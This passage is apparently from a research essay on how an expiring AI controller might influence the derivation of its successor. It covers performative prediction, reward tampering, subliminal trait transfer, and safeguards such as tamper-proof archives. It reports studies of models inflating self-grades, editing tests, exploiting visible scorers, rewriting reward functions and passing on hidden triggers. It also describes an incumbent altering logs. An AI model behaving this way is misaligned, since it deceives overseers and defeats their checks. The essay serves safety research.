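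Context swapping did not help here. It had no significant effect on how fast or how far readers changed when combined with copying, and it mainly slowed learning without copying. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable once the copies of an environment have become different, because the best recommendation for one audience may be wrong for another.

They acknowledge that the simulation is crude, and its results hold only when the audience starts out mixed and changes faster than individual interests do. It shows that copying winners can reveal an incentive, but not how often this happens in practice. Later work on recommenders has focused on the shifts themselves. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses past interactions to train a model of how users' preferences change. In simulations, the model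 effectively predicted how users would respond to a new recommender. Designers could use such predictions to reject a recommender that would move preferences outside a range they consider safe.

### Does a derivation copy its winners?

Population-based training copies the networks that scored well, but a derivation in the Open Agency Architecture does not use the old policy's score. Treating the incumbent's term as the inner loop and the derivation that follows as the outer loop therefore fails at the crucial step. That mapping is also an inference that goes beyond anything Krueger and colleagues tested. An incumbent that gave something up to make the next term easier would leave its successor an easier region, but the successor need not resemble it, so the incumbent's high score would not spread its traits to later policies.

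In practice, inheritance could return in several ways. Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so engineers may start with the incumbent's network and adjust it to the new model. This warm start passes on any behaviour that the new training doesn't remove. Search heuristics tuned on earlier successful searches could have a similar effect, because they may affect which of several acceptable policies the search finds first. If stakeholders renew a controller because it performed well, they copy it exactly. Designers may also reintroduce inheritance informally by keeping the reward settings and modelling assumptions of controllers they were pleased with.

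Suppose ten regions each have a controller, and after each term a national authority replaces the controllers of the two worst-scoring regions with copies of the two best. An ordinary controller scores 100. An investing controller spends 2 units to make its region worth 5 units more in the next term. It scores 98 in its first term, so the authority may well replace it then. But if the authority waits two terms before comparing, the investing controller scores 103 in its second term and the authority begins copying it to other regions. Its scores would be the same whether it had repaired pipes or driven out the farms that were hardest to supply. Rotating the controllers each term, a form of context swapping, would keep the investing controller's score at 98, while whichever controller took over its old region would score 105. Real regions differ, however, so rotation could fail as it did with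 the recommenders.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives a more general account of such competition. In its model, AI programs design their own descendants, and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. This amount is the program's fitness. A program's long-run success depends on the fitness of its whole line of descendants. If program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, its line grows threefold in five generations. If program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2, its line grows 32-fold in the same period.

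Fitness need not rise over time in this model, and can even fall to zero, because a successful program may design poor descendants. Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest reachable value if fitness is bounded and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. Self-perpetuation therefore helps make selection reliable. This is useful if people reward the right thing. But if deceiving evaluators adds to the fitness a program gets from its real ability, selection favours both. Harris suggests that objective criteria for reproduction could reduce this risk. His model leaves out communication between AI systems and doesn't let them adapt their designs to what people do.

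*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) found a related problem in simulated populations selected by imperfect alignment tests. Even when test scores correlated at 0.8 with real value, some deceptive beliefs could spread to the whole population. Deception fell significantly only when the simulation combined better evaluators, adaptive tests, and mutation.

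Both models matter most for successions in which AI systems do much of the derivation, as the modellers and elicitors of the Open Agency Architecture would. An AI system that helps to build a successor may also have views about what counts as its own survival. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on plain statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or its goal, without including any preferences or intentions. After being taught that "I" refers to their weights, models approved a redundant copy of themselves in 53% of responses, compared with 15% without this training. When given control over a successor, models whose self-description allowed for more than one self tended to build it as their own continuation. The copying figures come from written scenarios in which the models' choices had no real consequences.

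### Persistence without winners

A policy can also become common without scoring well if the records it leaves lead people back to it. An uninformative record, for example, can make a cautious derivation reproduce the incumbent. Suppose controllers are either steady or varied. A steady controller never changes its rule, and its successor is also steady 90% of the time. A varied controller tries different settings, so modellers learn more from its records, and the kind of successor they derive depends more on other considerations. That successor is varied 60% of the time and steady 40%.

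Beginning with a varied controller, the chance that a steady one is in office after each succession is

40%, 60%, 70%, 75%, 77.5%, …

The chance approaches 80%, the share *s* at which *s* = 0.9*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*). With twenty-year terms, it would reach 77.5% after a century. Nobody in this example compares scores or copies a network, and neither kind of controller earns more than the other. Steady controllers predominate only because they are more likely than the other kind to be succeeded by their own kind. The percentages are invented, but any others that kept that difference would also make steady controllers predominate.

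Chance alone can have a similar effect on data. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how, when developers train each generation of models on the previous generation's output, the models lose rare abilities first and drift towards their most common behaviour. The paper compares this to genetic drift, which makes rare surnames disappear from small villages although nothing selects against them. New real data would counteract the loss, as newcomers do in a village. In a water region, a rarely used emergency procedure might similarly drop out of the records because no emergency occurred during one term.

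### An estimate that moves its own target

The theory of performative prediction shows where a long series of derivations will end up, at least in simple cases. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

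Suppose the water controller supplies more pressure when it expects more demand, and people use more water when the pressure is higher. Measure demand in units of 100 million litres a day. If every extra unit in the forecast adds half a unit to demand, and modellers set each new forecast to the demand they last observed, then

next forecast = 1 + 0.5 × current forecast

If the first forecast is 0, the next ones are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. They approach 2, the forecast that produces a demand equal to itself, and their distance from 2 halves each time. Forecasts that start at 10 also approach 2, passing through 6, 4, 3 and 2.5.

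Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from using it. Retraining it on those data would return the same model, as it does for a forecast of 2. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The constant γ describes how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The forecast meets this condition because its ε is 0.5.

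If ε is too large, retraining can go on forever without settling. Suppose people save water when the company announces high demand, so that the next forecast is 1 minus the current one. Starting from 0, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example in which no stable model exists. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) found that retraining converges in a wider range of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. If the water company's modellers average the demand of the last two terms as soon as they have two, the forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.5625, and they settle at 0.5.

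The same arithmetic shows how long one policy's influence on later ones lasts. Suppose that two possible first policies differ by 1 unit in some setting, and that each derivation multiplies the difference by a constant:

| Multiplier per derivation | Difference left after five derivations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 2.49 |

With a multiplier of 0.5, almost nothing remains of the first policy's choice after five terms. A cautious derivation that reproduces the incumbent has a multiplier of 1, so it preserves the choice indefinitely. The feedback can have a lasting effect even when each policy's influence fades. The forecasts settle at 2 whatever their starting value, whereas demand would have stayed at 1 if planning for more demand had not encouraged it.

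### Stable is not the same as best

A stable model fits the conditions it has produced, but another model might have produced better ones. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss after accounting for its own effect on the data. In one of their examples, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome whose probability depends partly on the prediction. In a water region, the outcome might be whether a household installs a power shower, which becomes more likely if the controller predicts it and raises the pressure.

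Suppose that for one group of households the model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The other group is the mirror image. Perdomo and colleagues' formulas then give two different answers:

| Model | θ | Predicted probability | True probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

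The stable model's predictions come true. The optimal model overstates the probability because this pushes more households into doing the same thing, which makes the group easier to predict. Its score improves through an auto-induced distributional shift. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive to shift the data is present in both cases. Repeated retraining keeps it hidden because each round treats the data as given, while optimising for the final result reveals it. Designers who chose successors by their total effect on later data would therefore reward the search for finding policies that steer people.

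Stability is not a safe alternative in itself. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is well-behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which retraining converges to the only stable model, which has the highest loss of any model once its effect on the data is counted.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) comes closest to a mathematical treatment of succession. In its framework, the chosen policy changes both the rewards and how the environment responds to actions, and the designers then optimise again for the changed environment. This process converges to a stable policy if the designers regularise the objective and the environment meets certain conditions. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement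 Learning* (2025) reports that all earlier work on such problems settled for stable policies that are not the best available, and looks for a method that reaches the optimal one. If a controller's reward depends on what people want, such a method might succeed by making people easier to satisfy.

These theorems assume that the environment always responds to a given policy in the same way, but a region's response changes over twenty years. Mandal and colleagues also do not model a change in specification or a bargain between stakeholders. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, and five successions a century may not bring the policy very close.

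### Traits that pass through filtered data

In all these examples, a person who studied the data could in principle see what the policy had changed. Work on subliminal learning suggests that some traits can pass from one language model to another through data that seem unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for instance, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student is never shown the instruction, but it may now name cats much more often when asked for its favourite animal.

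According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, the starting network from which developers make both. Their mathematical explanation is that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's output moves the student in the teacher's direction if the two began with the same weights. This could matter if people build each term's policy from the same network and use data that the incumbent generated, such as forecasts that fill gaps in the logs. Nobody has tested subliminal learning in such a setting, so this connection is also an inference.

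Later experiments give conflicting evidence about how robust the effect is. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, which raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. When they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, the share was only 12.9%. The effect also depended on how many parameters they adjusted, and it disappeared when they retrained the whole network. They regard subliminal learning as a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of weights added to a frozen network.

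*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect after retraining a whole network, although the network was much smaller. It also found that teacher and student don't have to share a starting point. When they were the same model, 97% of trained students named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any student in a control group, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, this was true of 19% of students, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A few of these pairs showed large gains, up to 61.1 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two larger models from different families. Using a different base model for each derivation would therefore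 usually weaken the transfer, but might not eliminate it.

Reading the data would probably not reveal such a trait. Tang and colleagues measured how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then drew new numbers at random in the same proportions. The randomly drawn numbers still produced 40–92% of the effect in one family of models, but only 5–36% in another.

The traits that transfer are not always trivial. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and of a tendency to cheat in an environment where the model acts on its own, but stresses that the effect depends heavily on the set-up. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students wrote the training text themselves and a misaligned teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next word. Filtering removed 15–20% of the samples, but after three rounds of training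 the students were as misaligned as those trained on unfiltered text.

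## When does influence over succession become tampering with oversight?

The oversight process consists of the people, records, monitors and reviews that judge a policy and decide what replaces it. An incumbent can change its successor without interfering with that process. Suppose one incumbent improves its region's water treatment works, and nitrate in the tap water falls from 40 to 20 milligrams per litre. The next world model contains the lower figure, and residents ask for less monitoring. Another incumbent never varies its pump settings, so the modellers can't tell how strongly the pumps affect pressure. A third alters the pressure log, which is one of the oversight records, so reviewers see 2 nights of low pressure instead of 12.

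All three policies influenced their successors, but most people would say that only the one that altered the log tampered with oversight. They might be judging by how the policy exerted its influence, what incentive it had to do so, or whether its overseers would likely object. Each of these reasons leads to a different test, and the tests often give different results.

### Route, incentive and endorsement

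An action fails the route test if it would change what the reviewers read even with the real state of the region held fixed. Improving the treatment works isn't tampering, because the nitrate readings fell only as a result of the water becoming cleaner. Altering the log is tampering, because the log would be wrong whatever the pressure had been. The constant pump settings pass the test, since the log accurately records an uneventful term. Cutting the number of leak inspections would fail it, because the same pipes would then produce fewer reports.

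Replacing worn meters would fail too, even though it makes the readings more accurate. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by specifying an intended range for the relationship between the world and the readings, and counting a change as tampering only if it takes the relationship outside that range. The paper defines the relationship, somewhat loosely, by how a reading would respond if someone changed the feature that matters for the task. If the pressure in a district drops by 10%, for example, the log should show a drop of about 10%. The choice of feature matters because a match held under a thermostat doesn't affect how the thermometer works, but it does stop the reading from following the temperature of the room.

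The route test is hardest to apply to people, because they belong to both the region and the oversight process. The householder changed as a resident when she came to love her green lawn. If an elicitor flatters her into dropping an objection, it has interfered with her as a reviewer, though the specification may record both changes in the same way.

Under the incentive test, an influence is tampering if the policy gains from it. This helps predict which behaviour will become more common as policies grow more capable, but it is a poor definition of tampering. Suppose a strictly time-bounded incumbent overwrites old logs to make room for forecasts. This does not count as tampering under the test, because the incumbent gains nothing from the effect on its successor, yet the reviewers still lose the logs. The test also wrongly includes supplying clean water when the incumbent's objective rewards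 renewal, since the incumbent then gains from influencing the review by doing what the stakeholders want.

By the endorsement test, an influence is tampering if the overseers would object to the route once they knew of it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a similar standard when it grades incidents. One scale measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries, and another measures what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. In the water region, overseers would welcome the new meters and object to the altered log. Their view of the constant pump settings would depend on how much harm an experiment could do. They might accept the settings if a test could cut off a hospital's water, but not if a harmless one-day trial would have been enough.

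A weakness of the endorsement test is that the incumbent may have shaped the overseers' standards. After twenty years under a controller that publishes no logs, people may see nothing wrong with secrecy. At the start of the term, designers could ask the overseers which routes they would accept, but the overseers may later learn good reasons to change their minds.

| What the incumbent does | Tampering by route? | Tampering by incentive? | Tampering by endorsement? |
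|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the water, with no prospect of renewal | No | No | No |
| Cleans the water to win renewal | No | Yes | No |
| Never varies the pumps | No | No | Depends on the cost of a test |
| Replaces worn meters | Yes, unless the intended range allows it | No | No |
| Overwrites the logs to free storage | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alters the logs to win renewal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A workable definition is that an incumbent tampers with oversight if it changes how evidence reaches the overseers, or how they judge it, in a way they would have rejected beforehand. An incumbent that never varies its pumps is not tampering by this definition, although the resulting ignorance may harm its successor more than a small error in the log would. The incumbent's incentive still matters, because it determines whether designers should expect the behaviour to recur and adapt when they try to stop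 it.

### A diagram of a succession

The arrows used earlier to trace an agent's incentives come from a type of graph called a causal influence diagram. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards, and circles everything else. Solid arrows show possible effects, as before, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

In a diagram of the water succession, a square represents the incumbent's actions and a diamond represents its reward before the end date. Circles represent the region, the current readings, the archived records, the stakeholders' wishes, the next world model, the next specification, the review and the successor. The actions affect the region, and the region affects the reward, the readings, the records and the wishes. A dotted arrow runs from the readings back to the actions. The records lead to the world model. The world model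 and the wishes lead to the specification. All of these lead to the successor, subject to a review that also draws on the region and the records.

Two of the paths through this diagram are:

actions → region → records → world model → successor

actions → records → world model → successor

The shorter path exists only if the incumbent can change the records directly, and the route test is a search for such paths. Either path reaches the reward only if the stakeholders can renew the incumbent and its objective counts the next term. In that case, an arrow runs from the review to the reward, and influence through either path could increase the reward. Everitt and colleagues caution that a diagram can establish only that an incentive is absent, because an arrow allows for an effect that may not occur in a particular region.

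They also give a rule that if every path from a quantity to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that quantity is to make it more informative. The incumbent uses its current pressure readings to set the pumps, so it benefits when they are accurate. The rule doesn't cover a separate report for the reviewers, because the incumbent can run the pumps equally well whatever the report contains.

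### Reward functions and their inputs

Everitt and colleagues developed their analysis for reward tampering, in which an agent improperly influences the process that calculates its reward. Designers expect the reward function to match their intentions, now or eventually, as long as certain conditions hold, such as the agent not interfering with the code or the users' corrections. In reward-function tampering, the agent influences the function itself and makes one of those conditions fail. In input tampering, the agent leaves the function unchanged but corrupts the information the function receives. The incumbent would be tampering with the function if it lowered the pressure target in the scoring program, and with the input if it caused a meter to over-read.

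Their main example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The users want to give +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but the initial reward function has the signs reversed. A user on the grid will correct the function if the agent passes by, and another square lets the agent change the signs itself. An ordinary agent makes both signs positive and collects everything. With two rocks and one diamond in the goal area, it receives a reward of 3, while the users would score the result −1.

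A design that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber removes the direct gain from changing the function. An ordinary agent tries to maximise

Σ R(state at time *t*, function at time *t*)

The redesigned agent instead maximises

Σ R(state at time *t*, function now)

Since it judges the whole future by its present function, a more generous function tomorrow does nothing for its score today.

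A later change could still alter how the agent behaves, and the consequences depend on whether the agent plans for this. An agent that plans for the change foresees that a corrected reward function would make it remove the rocks it has gathered, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If the agent instead plans as if its present function will guide all its future actions, it neither avoids the user nor changes the signs. The user can then correct the function, and the agent gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues think the better choice depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting users change it.

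### What carries over to a successor

These results concern an agent that keeps acting while its reward function changes, so applying them to an expiring policy is an inference. But the comparison is reasonable, because Everitt and colleagues' diagram for agents that plan for change represents the agent at each step as a separate decision-maker with its own objective, much like a series of incumbent policies.

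The danger of planning for change also applies here. If an incumbent's end-of-term credit comes from a simulation of its likely successor, the incumbent gains by making the successor's specification resemble its own.

An incumbent could also value later outcomes but plan as if it would run the region forever. It would save water in the reservoirs because it would plan to use that water later. It would protect the logs if it planned to use them, and it would have no reason to steer a successor because its plans wouldn't include one. This avoids the choice between steering and carelessness that arises when designers only adjust the weight on later outcomes. But the incumbent might dig up a water main in its last week, planning to repair it the following month. It would also tend to build a region suited to its own continued rule, so it could heavily influence its successor without any incentive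 to do so.

The proof that such an agent won't interfere depends on two assumptions. The first is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption fails when the succession is public, because farmers may plant orchards in expectation of the next specification. The second is that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on which function is in force. A clause requiring the next specification to guarantee water in August would violate this assumption and give the incumbent a direct reason to influence the drafting.

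Everitt and colleagues also analyse agents that treat people's feedback as evidence about a fixed intended goal, which makes the learning uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. Under similar assumptions, such an agent's only possible reason to affect the feedback is to make it more informative. An incumbent of this kind might run a pump test or consult residents more carefully, but it might also interrogate people forcefully or ignore a correction it judged uninformative. Ignoring corrections can be a serious failure for a single agent, but it matters less in a succession because people can write the correction into the next specification whether or not the incumbent accepts it.

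The remedies for input tampering apply less well to succession. Everitt and colleagues examine Bill Hibbard's proposal to reward an agent for what it believes about the world instead of what its sensors show. The agent then gains nothing by faking a reading, as long as its beliefs remain accurate and the reward function interprets them correctly. But the modellers who derive a successor read the logs, not the incumbent's beliefs. Designers could hand over the beliefs as well, but the next world model might misinterpret them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of two models that both have 90% confidence in the same state, but one represents this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A successor that assumed the wrong order would assign 90% probability to a state its predecessor considered 10% likely.

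Another remedy bases the reward on the agent's whole history of observations and actions. In principle, such a reward function could withhold reward from any agent that had departed from an honest policy. But Everitt and colleagues note that once a new reward function replaces the old one, the old one can no longer penalize the agent. An expiring specification has the same limitation. If reviewers discover after the end date that the incumbent corrupted a record in its final hour, the old specification can no longer reduce the incumbent's reward.

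### Dalrymple's reply and the boundary of the model

In the Open Agency Architecture, designers check a policy before deploying it instead of relying on later punishment. Dalrymple's claim that model-checking against the whole world model rules out sensor tampering can therefore serve as a reply to the concern about tampering. The design also appears to remove the incentive to tamper, because the score can depend on the modelled pressure itself, which a false reading would not change. In the comments on his post, Dalrymple adds that a model-checker works with the entire neural network, whereas a person interpreting one can examine only the parts that make sense to them.

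Credal sets strengthen this reply. A commenter summarising part of the plan explained that, for any harmful scheme, at least one model in the set should predict the harm. The designers therefore don't have to know which model is correct, as long as one of them includes the route by which the scheme would cause harm.

As with meter wear, however, the guarantee doesn't cover anything the models leave out, which may include parts of the succession. Dalrymple's post doesn't discuss succession, so applying the objection there is an inference. Suppose the models describe pumps, pipes and meters but not the archive where the company stores its readings. Two policies that treat the pumps, pipes and meters identically will receive the same correct proof, even if one of them destroys the archive. Widening the credal set won't help if none of its models includes an archive.

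Adding the archive would be fairly easy, but the people and AI services who use it are harder to model. To prove a limit on the incumbent's influence over the next world model, the designers would have to describe how modellers will revise the present one, how stakeholders will form their wishes, and how reviewers will respond to a report. The specification would still need a clause that distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable influence on these people.

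Dalrymple has reasons not to include the whole oversight process in the model. For a temporary system that only has to prevent catastrophe, he prefers a fixed "Cartesian" boundary between the agent and the world, with rules that connect the two. He thinks policies built on one alternative, a theory that treats the agent as part of the world it reasons about, would fail conservative safety requirements because they would pursue consequences without a limited scope and be aware of their own situation. The alternative would probably also take more computing power. Including the reviewers in the model lets the checker detect a plan to mislead them, but it also adds a description of the reviewers that the policy search could use to find such a plan.

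The best answer to the objection is that the designers don't need a model of the reviewers if they control everything that passes between the incumbent and the reviewers' records. They could let the incumbent send commands only to pumps and valves, and have separate software copy the readings into an archive that the incumbent can't change. They would then only need to prove that this software works and that no permitted command corrupts a reading. This design removes the direct arrow from the incumbent's actions to the archive, and it is much more feasible to prove something about a small piece of software than about an electorate. A fixed boundary would help by making the permitted channels explicit.

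This answer is persuasive for files and meters, but the incumbent would still influence its successor by changing the region and its residents' lives. The answer also depends on the barrier holding. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. They prefer to remove the agent's incentive to tamper, which designers could combine with a barrier.

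### Do trained models interfere with their own evaluation?

Recent experiments examine whether AI models interfere with the process that scores their work, a simpler question than whether a policy would interfere with the choice of its replacement. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) provides the most direct test. It trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three reward schemes. In the control scheme, the reward came from an external measure of quality. In the "honest" scheme, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" scheme, the model's grade was the reward.

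Their theory predicts that inflating the grade in the selfgrade scheme gains at least 1 − *r* if an inflated grade always earns 1, honest work earns at most *r*, and the same options remain open afterwards. In the summarisation task, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control scheme. Its self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the selfgrade scheme and 0.55 in the honest scheme. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, but the link to the reward added about 0.37. Inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the correct answer is clearer. Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and manipulate its score at the same time.

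The models were small, and reporting a higher number is the simplest form of manipulation. But Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades don't affect the reward, because they could influence human trust, deployment decisions or the choice of future training data. An incumbent that reports on its own term could affect all three.

Larger models also interfere with evaluations, but how often they do so depends heavily on the task. A benchmark called ImpossibleBench gives coding agents tests that contradict the written specification. As *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) explains, an agent can pass only by cheating, and some agents do so by changing the tests. *The Memory Trap* (2026) ran recent Claude models on 348 of these tasks, with and without notes from earlier sessions. The following shares cover only the runs that finished:

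| Model | Cheated without notes | Cheated with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 60% |

These figures include cheating that doesn't alter the tests, so they are not rates of tampering. The notes came from benign interactions, yet they made four of the five models more likely to cheat later. The records one policy leaves might likewise change how its successor treats its own evaluation, although the experiment didn't test this.

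Cheating is much rarer when honest work can earn a good score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that could be completed honestly but also offered shortcuts, including chances to tamper with the evaluation. The share of runs in which a model exploited a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. The share was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base architecture and initial training. The two models differ in all of their later training, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the difference. Some models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so good behaviour on easy work is limited evidence of good behaviour on difficult work.

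*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis et al., 2026) tested more recent models on engineering tasks that took up to 18 hours and found attempts to cheat in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3%. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, the agents' final work also scored an average of 18 points out of 100 higher on cases they had been able to test than on hidden ones. A policy that fits the conditions in its record could mislead its successor's designers in the same way, even if it has never altered the record.

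Access to the scoring process may encourage cheating. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the entire scoring function. METR notes that harder tasks and differences in the software around the model may also have contributed to the gap. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, apparently mainly to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

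The evidence on direct changes to a reward function is weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on tasks that became progressively easier to exploit. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in less than 1% of cases in new environments, but further training against exploitation didn't eliminate it. The review describes the result as concerning but notes that such a sequence of tasks may not arise in ordinary training.

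Better-designed evaluations reduce the problem. Thaman cut the rate of exploitation from about 6.5% to 0.8% with simple changes to the environment, without making the models less successful at their tasks. In OWE-Bench, no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader ran separately and used its own clean copy of the checking code. A water company could protect its logs and scoring software in a similar way, but it couldn't separate the stakeholders from the incumbent, whose decisions affect their lives throughout its term.

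## How can designers limit and detect this influence?

Designers can improve the evidence that reaches the modellers and remove some of a water controller's incentives to steer the derivation of its successor, but they can't keep it from affecting the people who will help with that derivation. Each safeguard covers only some of the routes of influence, and most have drawbacks that grow as designers rely on them more.

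### Measurements that the incumbent doesn't control

The pressure record was uninformative because the incumbent always corrected by the same multiple of the deviation. An independent party, such as a regulator's laboratory, can break this pattern by adding small random amounts to the pump settings. The correction becomes

u = −0.7x + e

where *e* is the random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The pressure deviation an hour later is then

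x′ = 0.5x + be + noise

The modellers know *e*, so they can estimate *b*, the strength of the pumps, from how closely the pressure follows it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of their estimate after *n* hours is about

1/(0.1 × √n)

After 10,000 hours, or about fourteen months, the standard error is 0.1. An estimate of 1 would then put *b* between roughly 0.8 and 1.2. Households would hardly notice the experiment, because the random amounts raise the variance of the pressure by only 1%, to (1 + 0.1²)/(1 − 0.5²).

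Given that range for *b*, the cautious method described earlier chooses a gain of 1.2 for the successor, whether the incumbent's gain was 0.7 or 0.9. Without the experiment, the sign of *b* was in doubt, and the method copied the incumbent's gain.

The incumbent must not choose the random amounts, even if it has no reason to mislead anyone. A good controller pumps harder when it expects the pressure to fall. If it also chose *e*, it would tend to pick high values just before a rise in demand, and *e* would be correlated with the noise. With a correlation of ρ, the modellers' estimate of *b* would be about

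1 + 10ρ

A correlation of only −0.1 reduces the estimate to 0, so the pumps seem to do nothing, and at −0.2 they seem to work in reverse. The incumbent must not see the amounts in advance either, because it could subtract them from its own commands and the pumps would again seem to do nothing. The laboratory should add the amounts after the incumbent has set the pumps, and publish them later.

The laboratory could also inspect randomly chosen pipes, which would avoid the biased leak counts, and check worn meters against a portable meter of a different make. Detecting tampering would require other equipment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, describes sensors that erase their private cryptographic keys when someone interferes with them. They can then no longer sign their readings, so an archive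 could reject them. This wouldn't detect a worn meter, which would keep its key and go on signing readings that are too low.

Independent measurement helps little with situations too dangerous to create. The laboratory would presumably stop its experiment during a drought, so the modellers would still not know how the pumps behave when a reservoir is nearly empty. Better measurement also doesn't stop people from getting used to high pressure.

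### Clauses that limit effects on records and people

Designers can limit the incumbent's influence by writing clauses into its specification, but a policy may be able to satisfy a clause without providing the protection it was meant to give. Suppose one clause requires at least 95% of pressure readings to reach the archive. Twelve nights of low pressure make up 3.3% of a year, so a policy could lose every reading from those nights and still comply. A better clause would require that the chance of losing a reading not depend on the reading's value. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues relate this kind of problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

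A clause can also limit influence on what stakeholders ask for. In the earlier example, expected support for larger reserves is 40 + 30*p* per cent, where *p* is the chance of rationing in the final year. A clause that keeps *p* between 0.25 and 0.35 would keep expected support between 47.5% and 50.5%, instead of anywhere from 40% to 70%. The drawback is that the incumbent might have to delay sensible rationing. A limit on how far it may draw down the groundwater would similarly protect the town's bargaining position.

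Such clauses need a model of how people respond. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the framework, concedes that the approach is less suitable when the outcome depends on individuals whose behaviour doesn't average out. The designers might predict how 400,000 households will respond to a dry summer, but not how a dozen representatives will respond to an elicitor's choice of words.

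The essay proposes a different limit for AI systems that might hide messages in their answers. If a system must prove both that its solution is correct and that no other solution is, it can convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. Designers could relax this by allowing several solutions and capping the information that the system's choice among them can carry. A commenter suggests treating people as safe from messages below some number of bits, with separate limits for a minute and a year, but adds that nobody knows what the safe numbers are. The commenter also notes that the timing of answers could carry hidden information, and that the physical environment affects people's minds too.

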